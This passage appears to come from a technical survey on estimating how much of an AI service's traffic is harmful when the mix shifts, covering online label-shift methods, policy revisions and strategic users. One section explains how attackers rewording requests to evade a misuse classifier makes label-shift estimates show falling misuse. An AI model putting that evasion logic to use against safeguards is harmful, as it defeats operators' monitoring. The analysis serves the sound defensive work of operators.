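So far we have assumed that the target mix is fixed. If it changes, the operator has to decide how far back to go when choosing requests for the estimate. A short window gives a noisy estimate because it contains too few requests, while a long one includes requests from before the mix changed.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day. The harmful share has been rising by 0.002 percentage points a day and has now reached 0.1%. The operator averages the estimates from the most recent days and knows the classifier's error rates exactly. The table shows the typical errors in the averaged estimate, in percentage points.

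| Window | Random error | Error from old data | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| 3 days | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 7 days | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| 14 days | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 30 days | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The best window here is a week, and it still gives an error of about 12% of the true share. If the share rose ten times as fast, the best window would be about a day and a half. A busier service could also use a shorter window, but a hundred times the traffic shortens it only by a factor of about five.

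The operator doesn't know in advance how fast the mix will change, and the shares of different harm categories may change at different speeds. Researchers have developed online label-shift algorithms to deal with this.

### Updating the mix request by request

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, were the first to study label shift as a continuing process. Their methods work as follows:

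1. Classify the next request with the current corrected scores.
2. Multiply the original classifier's prediction for it by the inverse of the confusion matrix. This gives an estimate of the mix from a single request.
3. Use that estimate to update the weights in the correction formula.
4. Repeat with the next request.

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a single flagged request gives an estimated harmful share of 111%, and a single passed request gives −0.56%. Neither is a possible share, but the average of these estimates is correct, so the methods differ mainly in how they average.

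Follow The History averages every estimate of the class shares so far, and a variant averages only a fixed number of recent ones. Online gradient descent uses each estimate to work out how a small change in the weights would affect the classifier's overall error, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. It can do this without labels because, under label shift, the overall error is the sum of each class's error rate times its share.

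Wu and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with a mix that moved between 55% dogs and 55% cats over 100,000 steps. The mix drifted steadily in one test and switched back and forth at fixed intervals in others. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified. The best fixed correction is the single set of weights that would have worked best over the whole period.

| Method | Steady drift | Switch every 100 steps | Switch every 1,000 | Switch every 10,000 |
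|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Best fixed correction | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| All history | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Last 100 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Last 1,000 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Last 10,000 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Gradient descent | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.1 |

A well-chosen window did best, but every window did badly when its length matched the time between switches, because for half of each phase most of the data in the window came from the previous phase. Misuse with a weekly cycle could cause the same problem for an operator who averages over a few days.

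They also tested text with a real change in the mix, using 233,748 computer science papers submitted to arXiv between 1991 and 2020. They sorted the papers by date and trained a classifier on the earliest half to predict each paper's category from its abstract. The last quarter, about 58,000 papers, served as the stream. Without correction, the classifier's error rate was 27.2%. Gradient descent reduced the error rate to 25.5% and averaging all history reduced it to 25.6%, about the same as the best fixed correction. A window of 100 papers raised the error rate to 30.1%, and even a window of 10,000 did slightly worse than using all history.

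Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a misuse classifier's situation, and the improvement was less than two points. The papers within each category probably also changed over the years, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

### Guarantees for a moving mix

Theorists judge an online method by its regret, which is how much worse it does than a benchmark. Wu and colleagues compare their methods with the best fixed correction and prove that, under assumptions about the classifier and the loss, the gap in average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T steps.

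Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, argue that matching a fixed classifier is too weak a goal when the mix keeps changing. They also criticise the guarantee for gradient descent for assuming that the loss is a convex function of the weights. Wu and colleagues had found the loss approximately convex in experiments, but Bai and colleagues argue that the assumption can hardly hold for a method that picks the highest-scoring class.

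Bai and colleagues instead use dynamic regret, which compares the method in each round with the best model for that round's mix. Their algorithm, ATLAS, estimates the current mix with BBSE, weights the labelled source examples to match it, and takes a small training step on the classifier. The right step size depends on how fast the mix changes, so ATLAS runs copies with different step sizes (only nine for 10,000 rounds) and gives more weight to those with lower estimated losses.

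The total dynamic regret of ATLAS grows at most in proportion to

V^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

where V is the sum of all changes in the class shares over the period. The algorithm doesn't need to know V. On synthetic data with a mix that switched periodically, ATLAS misclassified 4.3% of examples when 100 arrived per round, compared with 6.5% for a fixed window and 7.9% with no adaptation. With one example per round, its error was 6.0%. A version that also grouped past mixes into clusters and reused them brought that down to 5.1%, which might help with misuse campaigns that come and go.

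Continually updating a large guard model would take a lot of compute. In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) get the same rate without changing the model. They treat each round's estimate as a noisy measurement of the changing mix and feed the estimates to an online regression algorithm. The algorithm maintains running averages that start at different times and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted well, so in effect it uses a long window while the mix is stable and a short one after a change. They then put the current estimate into the usual correction formula.

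They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case. In the window example, the rate comes from balancing random error against error from old data, which gives a typical error proportional to the cube root of the speed of change. Alsulaimawi states a better rate, the square root, for a moving average that gradually reduces the weight of old requests. That looks optimistic, because a moving average involves the same trade-off.

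Baby and colleagues tested their method on photographs and arXiv papers, simulating changes in the mix over 1,000 rounds of ten examples each. The table shows the percentage of examples misclassified.

| Method | CIFAR-10, random jumps | arXiv, random jumps | arXiv, smooth cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 23 | 19 |
| All history | 11 | 20 | 14 |
| Fixed window | 11 | 20 | 14 |
| ATLAS | 13 | 21 | 16 |
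| Baby and colleagues' method | 10 | 19 | 14 |
| Correction with the true mix | 5.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 |

The adaptive method did slightly better than simple averaging when the mix jumped, but no better when the papers' mix changed smoothly. The bottom row uses the same classifier and formula, so the remaining gap comes entirely from not knowing the current mix. On the arXiv papers with random jumps, the best method achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

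Hu and Barria take a Bayesian approach, describing the unknown mix with a Dirichlet distribution. This treats the current estimate as if it came from some number of imaginary requests. Each new request adds its corrected scores to those counts, and the algorithm rescales the counts to get the new estimate. More imaginary requests make the estimate steadier but slower to change. The estimate settled after 1,500 to 2,000 images on CIFAR-100 and after about 10,000 on ImageNet. Those tests kept the target mix fixed, so they show how fast the method finds a new mix but not how well it follows a changing one.

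The update would need modification for misuse because the published formula also subtracts one from every class's count at each step. A class with 0.1% of the traffic gains only about one thousandth of a request per step on average, so its estimated share would drift towards zero. Alsulaimawi warns of a similar bias in methods that update the mix only from confident predictions. When harm is rare, confident "benign" predictions greatly outnumber confident "harmful" ones, so the estimated harmful share is too low.

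### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees hold when the class shares move in any order, including back and forth, and they don't require a forecast. Baby and colleagues even let an adversary choose the sequence of mixes. But the bounds weaken as the total movement grows, and they guarantee little if the mix changes greatly at every step.

These guarantees are also of little use for rare harms, because they apply to overall error. Suppose the harmful share at the service with 100,000 requests a day rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and falls back every week for a year. If each request counts as one step and constants are ignored, the bound allows extra errors on about 0.18% of requests. A classifier that allowed every request would be wrong on only 0.1% to 0.2% of them, so a method could meet the guarantee and still miss all the misuse.

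The theory also treats the confusion matrix as known. Baby and colleagues note that estimating it from N labelled examples gives an error proportional to 1/√N, and for simplicity they limit the number of rounds to about √N. With a million labelled examples, that would be about a thousand rounds.

Online methods require, above all, that the distribution of requests within each class stay the same from the source period to the last step, and that no new class appear. If attackers found a phrasing that halved recall, the estimated share of harmful requests would fall, and an online method would adjust as if about half the misuse had stopped.

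## Do harmful requests arise in the way label shift assumes?

The label-shift assumption is plausible when labels record what the user was trying to do, but less so when they record what a reviewer thought of the text. An operator may well have both kinds of label, and the assumption fails for both if the operator revises its policy. The assumption can fail in these ways even when no one is trying to evade the classifier.

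### Does the intent or the text come first?

Suppose a fraudster decides to cheat someone and then asks an AI system for a fake invoice. The intent comes first and shapes the wording. If twice as many fraudsters send requests and write them the way fraudsters did before, fraud's share of traffic roughly doubles while p(x|fraud) stays the same, as label shift assumes.

Now suppose someone posts a comment and readers then decide whether it is toxic, so the text comes before the label. If a bitter election brings more angry comments, the result is covariate shift, because the toxic share rises but readers would judge any particular comment as they did before.

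In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish causal learning, which predicts an effect from its cause (such as readers' verdicts from a comment), from anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effect (such as intent from wording). Fawcett and Flach had already made the same distinction between domains where the features cause the class and domains where the class causes the features.

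Both stories rely on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that produces a cause and the process that turns it into an effect share no information, so either can change while the other stays the same. Jin and colleagues treat this as an approximation and give a classroom as an exception, since someone who knows who will answer a question may adjust it. Misuse probably has exceptions too. For example, a video tutorial on invoice fraud could recruit new fraudsters and give them a script, so the number of fraudsters and the wording of their requests would change together.

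The evidence that the principle holds for text is indirect. Jin and colleagues found that it fits the results of more than 100 published experiments on learning from unlabelled text and 30 on adapting models to new domains, but those experiments covered common language tasks, not misuse.

### Which misuse labels record intent?

Jin and colleagues point out that intent classification is anticausal if the author reveals the intent before writing, but causal if other people read the text and annotate the intent they see in it. So even a label called "malicious intent" may record only how the text looked to annotators.

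An operator's labels may come from several sources. When investigators trace an account to a fraud ring, or a tester sets out to write a phishing request, the label reflects an intent that existed before the text. A reviewer who checks a conversation against the policy assigns the label after reading the text. The type of harm also matters. A reviewer can recognise sexual content from the text alone, but whether a port-scanning request is an attack depends on who is asking.

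In the earlier example, misuse falls tenfold and a request has a score of 0.3. If the labels record intent, the correct new score is about 0.04. Suppose instead that the labels are verdicts from reviewers who see only the text and call 30% of such requests harmful. Their verdicts don't depend on how many attackers there are, so the score should stay at 0.3, and the label-shift correction would make it about seven times too low.

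Reviewers' verdicts are also a poor substitute for intent when the mix changes. After attackers become rarer, a classifier trained on reviewers' verdicts still matches their verdicts but overestimates the chance that a given user is an attacker. A new round of reviews wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reviewers would make the same mistake.

The label-shift and covariate-shift assumptions can both hold when the text of a request determines its class. González and colleagues describe two classes whose features never overlap. If one class becomes more common, p(x|y) and p(y|x) both stay fixed, so the change is both label shift and covariate shift. The choice between the two assumptions therefore matters only for ambiguous requests, which are also the only requests whose scores a correction should change.

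*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) recommends that people who collect language data either use only one causal direction or record the direction for each pair of text and label. For misuse data, recording the direction would mean noting whether each label came from an investigation, a commissioned prompt or a review. The operator could then correct the scores for intent separately from the scores for content.

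### Fixed judgements don't guarantee fixed scores

If its labels record content, an operator might simply leave the scores alone. That is safe only if the calibration curve stays fixed, meaning that the share of harmful requests at each score is the same as before. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, show that the curve can move even when reviewers judge every text exactly as they used to. The share of harmful requests at a score s is an average over all requests x that receive that score:

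p(y|s) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|s).

The judgements p(y|x) are fixed, but the mix of requests at a given score, p(x|s), may change. Suppose that questions about lock-picking and knives both score 0.30, and that reviewers call half of the lock-picking questions and a tenth of the knife questions harmful. If the two are equally common, 30% of requests at that score are harmful. If knife questions become four times as common as lock-picking questions, the share falls to 18%.

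Label shift carries over from texts to scores, as BBSE requires. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that covariate shift generally doesn't. Covariate shift carries over reliably only if the score keeps all the information in the text that bears on the label.

In Tasche's example, a single number describes each case and follows a bell curve within each class. In the source data, 30% of cases are positive. The average of that number then rises while p(y|x) stays fixed, which raises the actual share of positives to about 76%. If we know only whether each case lies above or below the midpoint between the two class averages, and assume that each side has the same share of positives as before, we get an estimate of about 56%.

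An operator could avoid using the classifier's score. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) describes a method that weights each labelled source example by how much more or less common such examples have become. For a misuse classifier, the operator would have to compare the distributions of whole texts in the two periods, which is much harder than comparing scores.

### What a policy revision does

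A policy revision is an example of the concept shift described earlier. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), concept shift can occur when the definition of a class depends on a frame of reference. For misuse, that frame is the operator's usage policy.

Suppose 1% of requests violate the policy, and the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The operator then bans a kind of political persuasion that makes up another 0.5% of requests. The harmful share rises to 1.5%, but users send the same requests as before and the classifier gives them the same scores. Any method that estimates the share from unlabelled traffic therefore still returns 1%. Recall drops to about 60%, because the classifier flags the newly banned requests only as often as it flags permitted ones.

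When a policy starts to count one more of the things users want as harmful, p(y|x) and p(x|y) both change, so neither the covariate-shift assumption nor the label-shift assumption holds. Labels that record intent don't help, because users still want the same things and the policy change alters which of those intents count as harmful.

An operator that already labels persuasion as a separate class can avoid this problem by moving the whole class from benign to harmful, which leaves the distribution of requests within the class unchanged. This works only if the new policy follows the boundaries of existing classes.

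González and colleagues ran a similar test on Amazon reviews by changing how many stars a review needed to count as positive. Each star rating was equally common, so moving this threshold by one star changed the actual share of positive reviews by 20 percentage points while the reviews stayed the same. All six methods they tested got worse the further the threshold moved. The methods overestimated the positive share when the threshold rose and underestimated it when the threshold fell. By analogy, an operator would overestimate misuse after relaxing its policy and underestimate it after tightening the policy.

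As with hidden subclasses, errors sometimes cancelled by chance. When the positive share rose from 50% to 75%, averaging the classifier's scores underestimated it by about 15 percentage points, but using a stricter definition of a positive at the same time cancelled part of that error.

### How much does the wrong assumption cost?

Wu and Resnick divide the estimation of class shares into two phases. In the calibration phase, the researcher labels a sample of the source data, called the base dataset, and estimates how scores relate to labels. In the extrapolation phase, the researcher scores a new, unlabelled dataset and assumes that one part of that relationship still holds.

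If the calibration curve stays fixed, the estimated share of harmful requests is the average calibrated score. If the distribution of scores within each class stays fixed, as label shift assumes, the estimate comes from density matching, which Wu and Resnick call the mixture model.

They compared the two estimators on simulated data. In half of the simulations they drew each item's label first and then a score that depended on the label, so label shift held. In the other half they drew the score first and then a label from a fixed calibration curve. They ran both kinds of simulation with a strong classifier and a weak one. Every dataset had 20,000 items, and the calibration phase used up to 2,000 labels, spread across the range of scores. The table shows the average estimates over 1,000 repetitions.

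| What stayed fixed | Classifier | True share, old → new | Estimate assuming fixed class distributions | Estimate assuming a fixed calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class distributions | Strong | 20% → 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Class distributions | Weak | 20% → 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23% → 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31% → 33% | 98% | 33% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate under the right assumption. Under the wrong one, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 points and the weak one by 36 to 65.

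When the assumptions are wrong, a fixed calibration curve dampens changes in the estimated share of positive items, while fixed class distributions amplify them. If a fixed curve gives calibrated scores between 20% and 60%, their average stays in that range however the traffic changes. In the bottom row, positive and negative items had nearly the same distribution of scores, so the mixture model could account for a large change in scores only by estimating an extreme share.

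The choice between these assumptions can matter even with a good misuse classifier. The positive class made up at least a fifth of the data in these simulations, but only 1% of traffic was harmful in the first worked example. There, about 65% of flagged requests and 0.1% of passed ones were harmful. Suppose the share of requests that are flagged then falls from 1.395% to 0.59%. If the class distributions are fixed, the harmful share of traffic is now 0.1%, a 90% fall. If the harmful shares of flagged and passed requests are fixed instead, it is 0.48%, roughly half its earlier level.

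### A year of toxic comments

Wu and Resnick then applied both estimators to real comments on news stories, posted on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube during 2022. They used 15,564 stories that had at least ten comments on every platform. For each story, they took the same number of comments from each platform, so a controversial story that was popular on one platform couldn't distort the comparison.

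The classifier was Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. For calibration, five crowdworkers labelled each of about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, and the majority label was used. The scores were too high on all three platforms, with fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 judged toxic by the crowdworkers. The calibration curve differed somewhat by platform.

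They made a separate estimate for each of the 52 weeks. Their main estimates were that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. The sampling error was fairly small, but the two estimators differed by much more. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit when the class distributions were assumed to be fixed, but more toxic when the calibration curve was assumed to be fixed.

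Wu and Resnick prefer the fixed calibration curve for this task, partly because of how it handled a change to Perspective API in May 2022, when the API began to give many comments much lower scores. They fitted a new calibration curve for the new version, using the same labelled comments. The mixture model's estimates still dropped sharply that month, while the calibration curve's estimates rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter/X. Real toxicity is unlikely to have suddenly and lastingly fallen just then, so the steadier estimates look more believable.

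This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an estimator that dampens every change will look steady whether the classifier or the traffic changes. In the simulation, the estimate was 24% when the true share had tripled to 60%. The crowdworkers labelled only comments from 2021, so nobody knows which estimates for 2022 were closer to the truth.

The preference also may not carry over to misuse. In this study, a comment counted as toxic if it was likely to make readers want to leave the discussion, which is a judgement about the text. A fixed calibration curve is harder to defend when labels record whether a user was a fraudster. Wu and Resnick say they can offer only limited guidance on which assumption suits a real situation, though they suggest checking which one gives similar estimates with two different classifiers.

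### Which methods fail under which shift?

Tests under other kinds of shift are rare. The LeQua 2024 contest had three tasks with label shift and only one with covariate shift (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, 2024, *An Overview of LeQua 2024*). In 2023, González and colleagues made a broader comparison with their Amazon reviews. They trained each classifier on 5,000 reviews of books and electronics and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500.

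The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of their six methods. In the label-shift column, the share of positive reviews changed by about 50 points between the training and test data. In the other columns, half of the training reviews were positive and the product mix changed. In a full change, all training reviews were about electronics and all test reviews were about books. In a partial change, the share of book reviews rose by 50 points.

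| Method | Label shift | Full product change, share stays at 50% | Partial product change, share rises to 75% | Full product change, share rises to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 16.7 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 23.1 |
| Averaging scores | 16.0 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| BBSE | 8.9 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| Density matching | 3.0 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| EM | 2.4 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 23.6 |

EM was the best method under label shift but the worst when only the products changed. In that case, its estimate was off by 20 points even though the positive share had stayed the same. After the launch of a coding product, EM's estimates might likewise show a rise or fall in misuse that never happened.

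The results don't support leaving the scores uncorrected either. When the product mix changed partly and the positive share rose, EM's error was little more than a quarter of the error from averaging the uncorrected scores. González and colleagues therefore recommend averaging only when the class shares are unlikely to change much, which is when an operator has little need for an estimate. When the product mix changed completely and the positive share rose, every method was off by about 19 points or more.

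In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) repeated the comparison for covariate shift with newer language models, BERT and two of its relatives. Moreo trained the classifiers on reviews from one website (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp) and tested the methods on samples with a growing proportion of reviews from another. Averaging scores was the best of the standard methods. EM and two other label-shift methods usually did worse than counting predictions. In one test, those three were off by 18 to 22 points, compared with 10 for counting and 6 for averaging.

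For label shift, Moreo used ten tabular datasets, and the ranking almost reversed. The method that had estimated shares best under covariate shift came last of 13. A method that learns how changes in a classifier's confidence relate to changes in its accuracy did fairly well under both kinds of shift, but worse than the specialised methods under label shift.

Moreo's covariate-shift test favours averaging because all three review collections contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The true positive share therefore stayed near 50% however much the source of the reviews changed, which resembles the column in the table above where averaging did best. Moreo didn't test a change of website together with a change in the positive share.

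Moreo also measured how well calibrated the scores were after each method had adjusted them. Under label shift, EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling had the best average rank among 16 methods, at 5.5. Ordinary Platt scaling, fitted on source data without later adjustment, had an average rank of 9.8. Under covariate shift, EM did poorly, and Platt scaling did better than all four specialised calibration methods that Moreo used as references.

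## What fails when users adapt to the classifier?

When a classifier blocks users who want harmful output, they can reword their requests, leave the service, or turn to a kind of misuse that the operator hasn't labelled. Rewording breaks the label-shift assumption. Departures may leave it intact, but the classifier then affects the mix that the operator is trying to estimate. A new kind of misuse has no row in the confusion matrix. Rewording is the most dangerous for an operator who relies on label-shift estimates, because misuse appears to fall as the classifier misses more of it.

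### Rewording looks like a fall in misuse

Suppose the traffic in the three-class example keeps its original mix of 99% benign, 0.8% fraud and 0.2% cyberattack. Half of the people who send cyberattack requests reword them so that the classifier always labels them benign, and everyone else writes as before. The confusion-matrix row for cyberattacks changes from 40%, 10% and 50% to 70%, 5% and 25%, and recall halves from 60% to 30%.

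The classifier now predicts fraud for

0.99 × 0.003 + 0.008 × 0.90 + 0.002 × 0.05 = 1.027%

of requests. By the same sum it predicts cyberattacks for 0.288%, down from 0.338%. The operator doesn't know that the row has changed, and solves the BBSE equations with the old one:

0.897a + 0.097c = 0.00727

0.048a + 0.498c = 0.00088.

The solution is a = 0.008 and c = 0.001. BBSE therefore estimates that fraud is steady and that cyberattacks have halved, from 0.2% to 0.1% of traffic, although the number of cyberattacks hasn't changed. EM would give a similarly wrong estimate, because it also attributes a drop in high scores to a drop in attacks.

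The correction then roughly halves the weight of every cyberattack score. The lower score happens to be right for requests that the classifier labels as cyberattacks. Only 17% of them are now attacks, down from 30%, because fewer attackers write in ways the classifier recognises. But the lower score is harmful for requests that pass, because these are now more likely to be attacks. Per 100,000 requests, the classifier labels 140 cyberattacks as benign, up from 80, so the chance that a request labelled benign is a cyberattack rises from 0.08% to 0.14%. The correction lowers the estimate of that chance to 0.04%.

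A drop in recall can also hide a real increase. If cyberattacks had risen from 0.2% to 0.8% of traffic while recall halved, BBSE would estimate their share at 0.4%, so a fourfold rise would look like a doubling. If recall had fallen to a quarter of its old level, the operator would see almost no change.

### What strategic classification proves

Strategic classification is the problem of classifying people who change their inputs to get a better result. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier and wants to classify Contestant's original input x correctly. Contestant may replace x with another input y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so if x would be rejected, Contestant replaces it only if c(x, y) is less than 2 for some accepted y.

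Their opening example is a school that selects students by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents start buying books to get their children in. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 50 to get a child in. A cutoff of 100 then admits every child from a home with 50 or more. Raising the cutoff to 150 limits admission to the children the school originally wanted.

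This works because the school knows how far parents will go. Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy if the cost function is separable, which roughly means that the cost of changing an input is a function of the new input minus a function of the old one. For general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly doesn't exist.

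They also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function based on the revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute. Removing a link to malware, for example, is expensive because the message loses its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the cost function was partly wrong.

An operator of a misuse classifier would find this result hard to use because it would need to know how much effort attackers must spend on rewording, which language models have probably made easy. A stricter cutoff also hurts people who don't try to game the classifier, such as a child with 120 books whose parents don't buy more to meet the cutoff. The equivalent for an AI service is a benign user who writes one borderline request and gives up when the classifier blocks it.

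Later work relaxes some of these requirements. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) train a classifier on the inputs they expect users to send in response to it. When they don't know the cost function, they train for the worst case within a set of plausible ones. But the developer still needs to know something about how users will respond. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) study a developer who has data only from before deployment. They show that, for several kinds of response, this developer can still learn a nearly optimal classifier if the form of the response is known, but this is impossible if the response can be arbitrary.

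In the standard model, each user keeps the same label and changes only the input, so the class shares p(y) stay fixed while p(x|y) changes. Label-shift methods fail here because they assume that p(x|y) stays fixed and only p(y) changes.

When the label records something that rewording doesn't change, such as the user's intent, p(x) and p(y|x) both change, as Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) show in *Causal Strategic Classification*. The result therefore isn't covariate shift either, because that requires p(y|x) to stay fixed. The new probability that a given text is harmful is a weighted average of the old probabilities for all the texts that users turned into it. For example, if 990 harmless users send a certain text and ten attackers reword their requests into the same text, its probability of harm rises from 0 to 1%, and more data won't reveal which ten users are the attackers.

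The exception is a classifier that relies only on features that cause the outcome. An applicant who earns more to qualify for a loan is also more likely to repay it. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that, in a fully causal setting, p(x) changes but p(y|x) doesn't, which is covariate shift. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, such a classifier can reach zero error once users are willing to make a large enough effort, and it stays there if they try even harder.

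For misuse classifiers, this suggests relying on features that a request must keep to stay harmful, like the spammer's malware link. That could work when labels record content. It helps less when labels record intent, because changing the text of a request doesn't change why someone sent it. Even when this approach works, the result is covariate shift, which label-shift correction handles badly.

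### When blocked users leave

*Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) studies users who can't change their inputs but can choose between services. Its example is applicants for small digital loans, who go to whichever lender will approve them and stop applying if none will. A lender gets no data on people who never apply to it.

Services that retrain only on their current users can oscillate forever, even if a perfect classifier exists. A lender that has driven away the people who wouldn't repay no longer has examples of them, so its next classifier may accept them, and they come back. For certain loss functions, retraining on past users' data as well prevents this. The system then settles into a state where each service classifies its remaining users correctly and those with a negative label have left. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024)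 examines a related case in which people decide whether to apply at all, so the classifier determines who is in the data.

Shekhtman and Dean also cite a result that people who can choose between competing providers have no incentive to put effort into changing their inputs. If this carries over to misuse, an attacker who finds a service with weaker filters may switch to it instead of rewording their requests.

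Departures change the distribution of harmful requests if the people who leave are mostly those the classifier catches. Suppose 200 of every 100,000 requests are cyberattack requests, each from a different person, and the classifier always catches 120 of these people and always misses the other 80. If half of the people it catches leave, 60 whom it catches and 80 whom it misses remain, so recall falls from 60% to 43% even though nobody has reworded their requests.

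The table compares this with two other explanations for the same data. In all three cases the classifier predicts fraud for about 1.027% of traffic and cyberattacks for about 0.288%.

| What happened | True share of cyberattacks | Recall | Missed per 100,000 requests | BBSE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all attackers lost interest | 0.10% | 60% | 40 | 0.10% |
| Half of the attackers it catches left | 0.14% | 43% | 80 | 0.10% |
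| Half of all attackers reworded their requests | 0.20% | 30% | 140 | 0.10% |

BBSE's estimate is right only in the top row, where label shift holds. The operator can't tell from the predicted classes which row applies, and the number of missed attacks differs across the rows by a factor of 3.5.

### When the correction drives the traffic

Even when label shift holds and every estimate is right, the correction can cause problems by changing who uses the service. In the earlier example, requests score 0.3 and the operator blocks any request with more than a 5% chance of harm. If most attackers leave when the service blocks these requests and return when it doesn't, the harmful share could move between 0.1% and 1%.

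While the attackers are present, the operator correctly estimates a 30% chance of harm and starts blocking. When the attackers leave, the corrected estimate drops to 4% and the operator stops blocking. The attackers then return, and the cycle repeats indefinitely if the operator re-estimates the mix every week.

Suppose each blocked benign request counts as a loss of 1 and each missed harmful one as a loss of 19, the ratio behind the 5% threshold. With the attackers gone, 70 benign and 3 harmful requests remain of every 100 original ones. Blocking them gives a loss of 70, and letting them through appears to give a loss of only 3 × 19 = 57. But once the operator lets them through, the attackers return and the actual loss is 30 × 19 = 570. Blocking every week would give a loss of 70 a week, while following the correct probabilities gives an average of 320.

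Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that influence the data they are meant to predict. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on that distribution:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying it, so retraining would leave it unchanged. In the example, always blocking is optimal but not stable, because an operator who looks only at the current traffic has a reason to stop blocking.

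Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's counterexamples, it alternates between two values, as the operator does above. A classifier that blocks at a threshold is at particular risk, because a tiny change in a score can reverse a decision and send many users away at once.

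The stable model is close to the optimal one when users react only weakly, but it can be far from optimal otherwise. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which Perdomo and colleagues guarantee convergence.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds converges to performative stability. The online label-shift methods have guarantees of this general kind, but those guarantees no longer hold when users reword their requests. When users merely come and go, a stable outcome still isn't necessarily a good one.

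### A kind of misuse with no label

Suppose a new kind of misuse grows to 0.5% of traffic, while fraud stays at 0.80% and cyberattacks at 0.20%, both with the same wording as before. The classifier labels 80% of the new requests as benign, 15% as fraud and 5% as cyberattacks. BBSE then estimates fraud at 0.88% and cyberattacks at 0.24%. The operator sees small rises in two familiar categories and a harmful total of 1.12% instead of the true 1.5%.

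*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) examines when the share of a new class can be recovered. It assumes that the known classes' shares may change while the distribution of requests within each class stays fixed. New traffic is then a weighted sum of the known distributions and an unknown one. Without further conditions, the new class's share can't be uniquely determined, because growth in fraud would produce the same traffic as a new class that looks exactly like fraud.

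They prove that there must be some set of inputs where the new class never occurs and where the distributions of the known classes are linearly independent. That condition is necessary but not sufficient. Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

- *Strong positivity*: every known class has some inputs that no other class produces, including the new one.
- *Separability*: the new class never overlaps with the known ones, whose distributions are linearly independent.

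Strong positivity makes the calculation simple. Suppose 20% of benign requests are of a type that no harmful user sends. When 99% of traffic was benign, these requests made up 19.8% of it. If they now make up 19.7%, the benign share has fallen to 19.7%/0.20 = 98.5%. The operator does the same for fraud and cyberattacks, finds 0.8% and 0.2%, and concludes that the remaining 0.5% of traffic is new.

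The new class's share is what remains after subtracting the other estimated shares, so errors in those estimates carry over to it. With a million requests, random variation in the 19.7% figure alone makes the benign share uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points either way, nearly the size of the new class.

Garg and colleagues' own method, PULSE, is designed to keep such errors from adding up over many classes:

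1. Train a classifier on the known classes.
2. Estimate their shares relative to one another, using requests with scores so high that nearly all of them belong to the predicted class.
3. Resample the labelled source data to match those shares.
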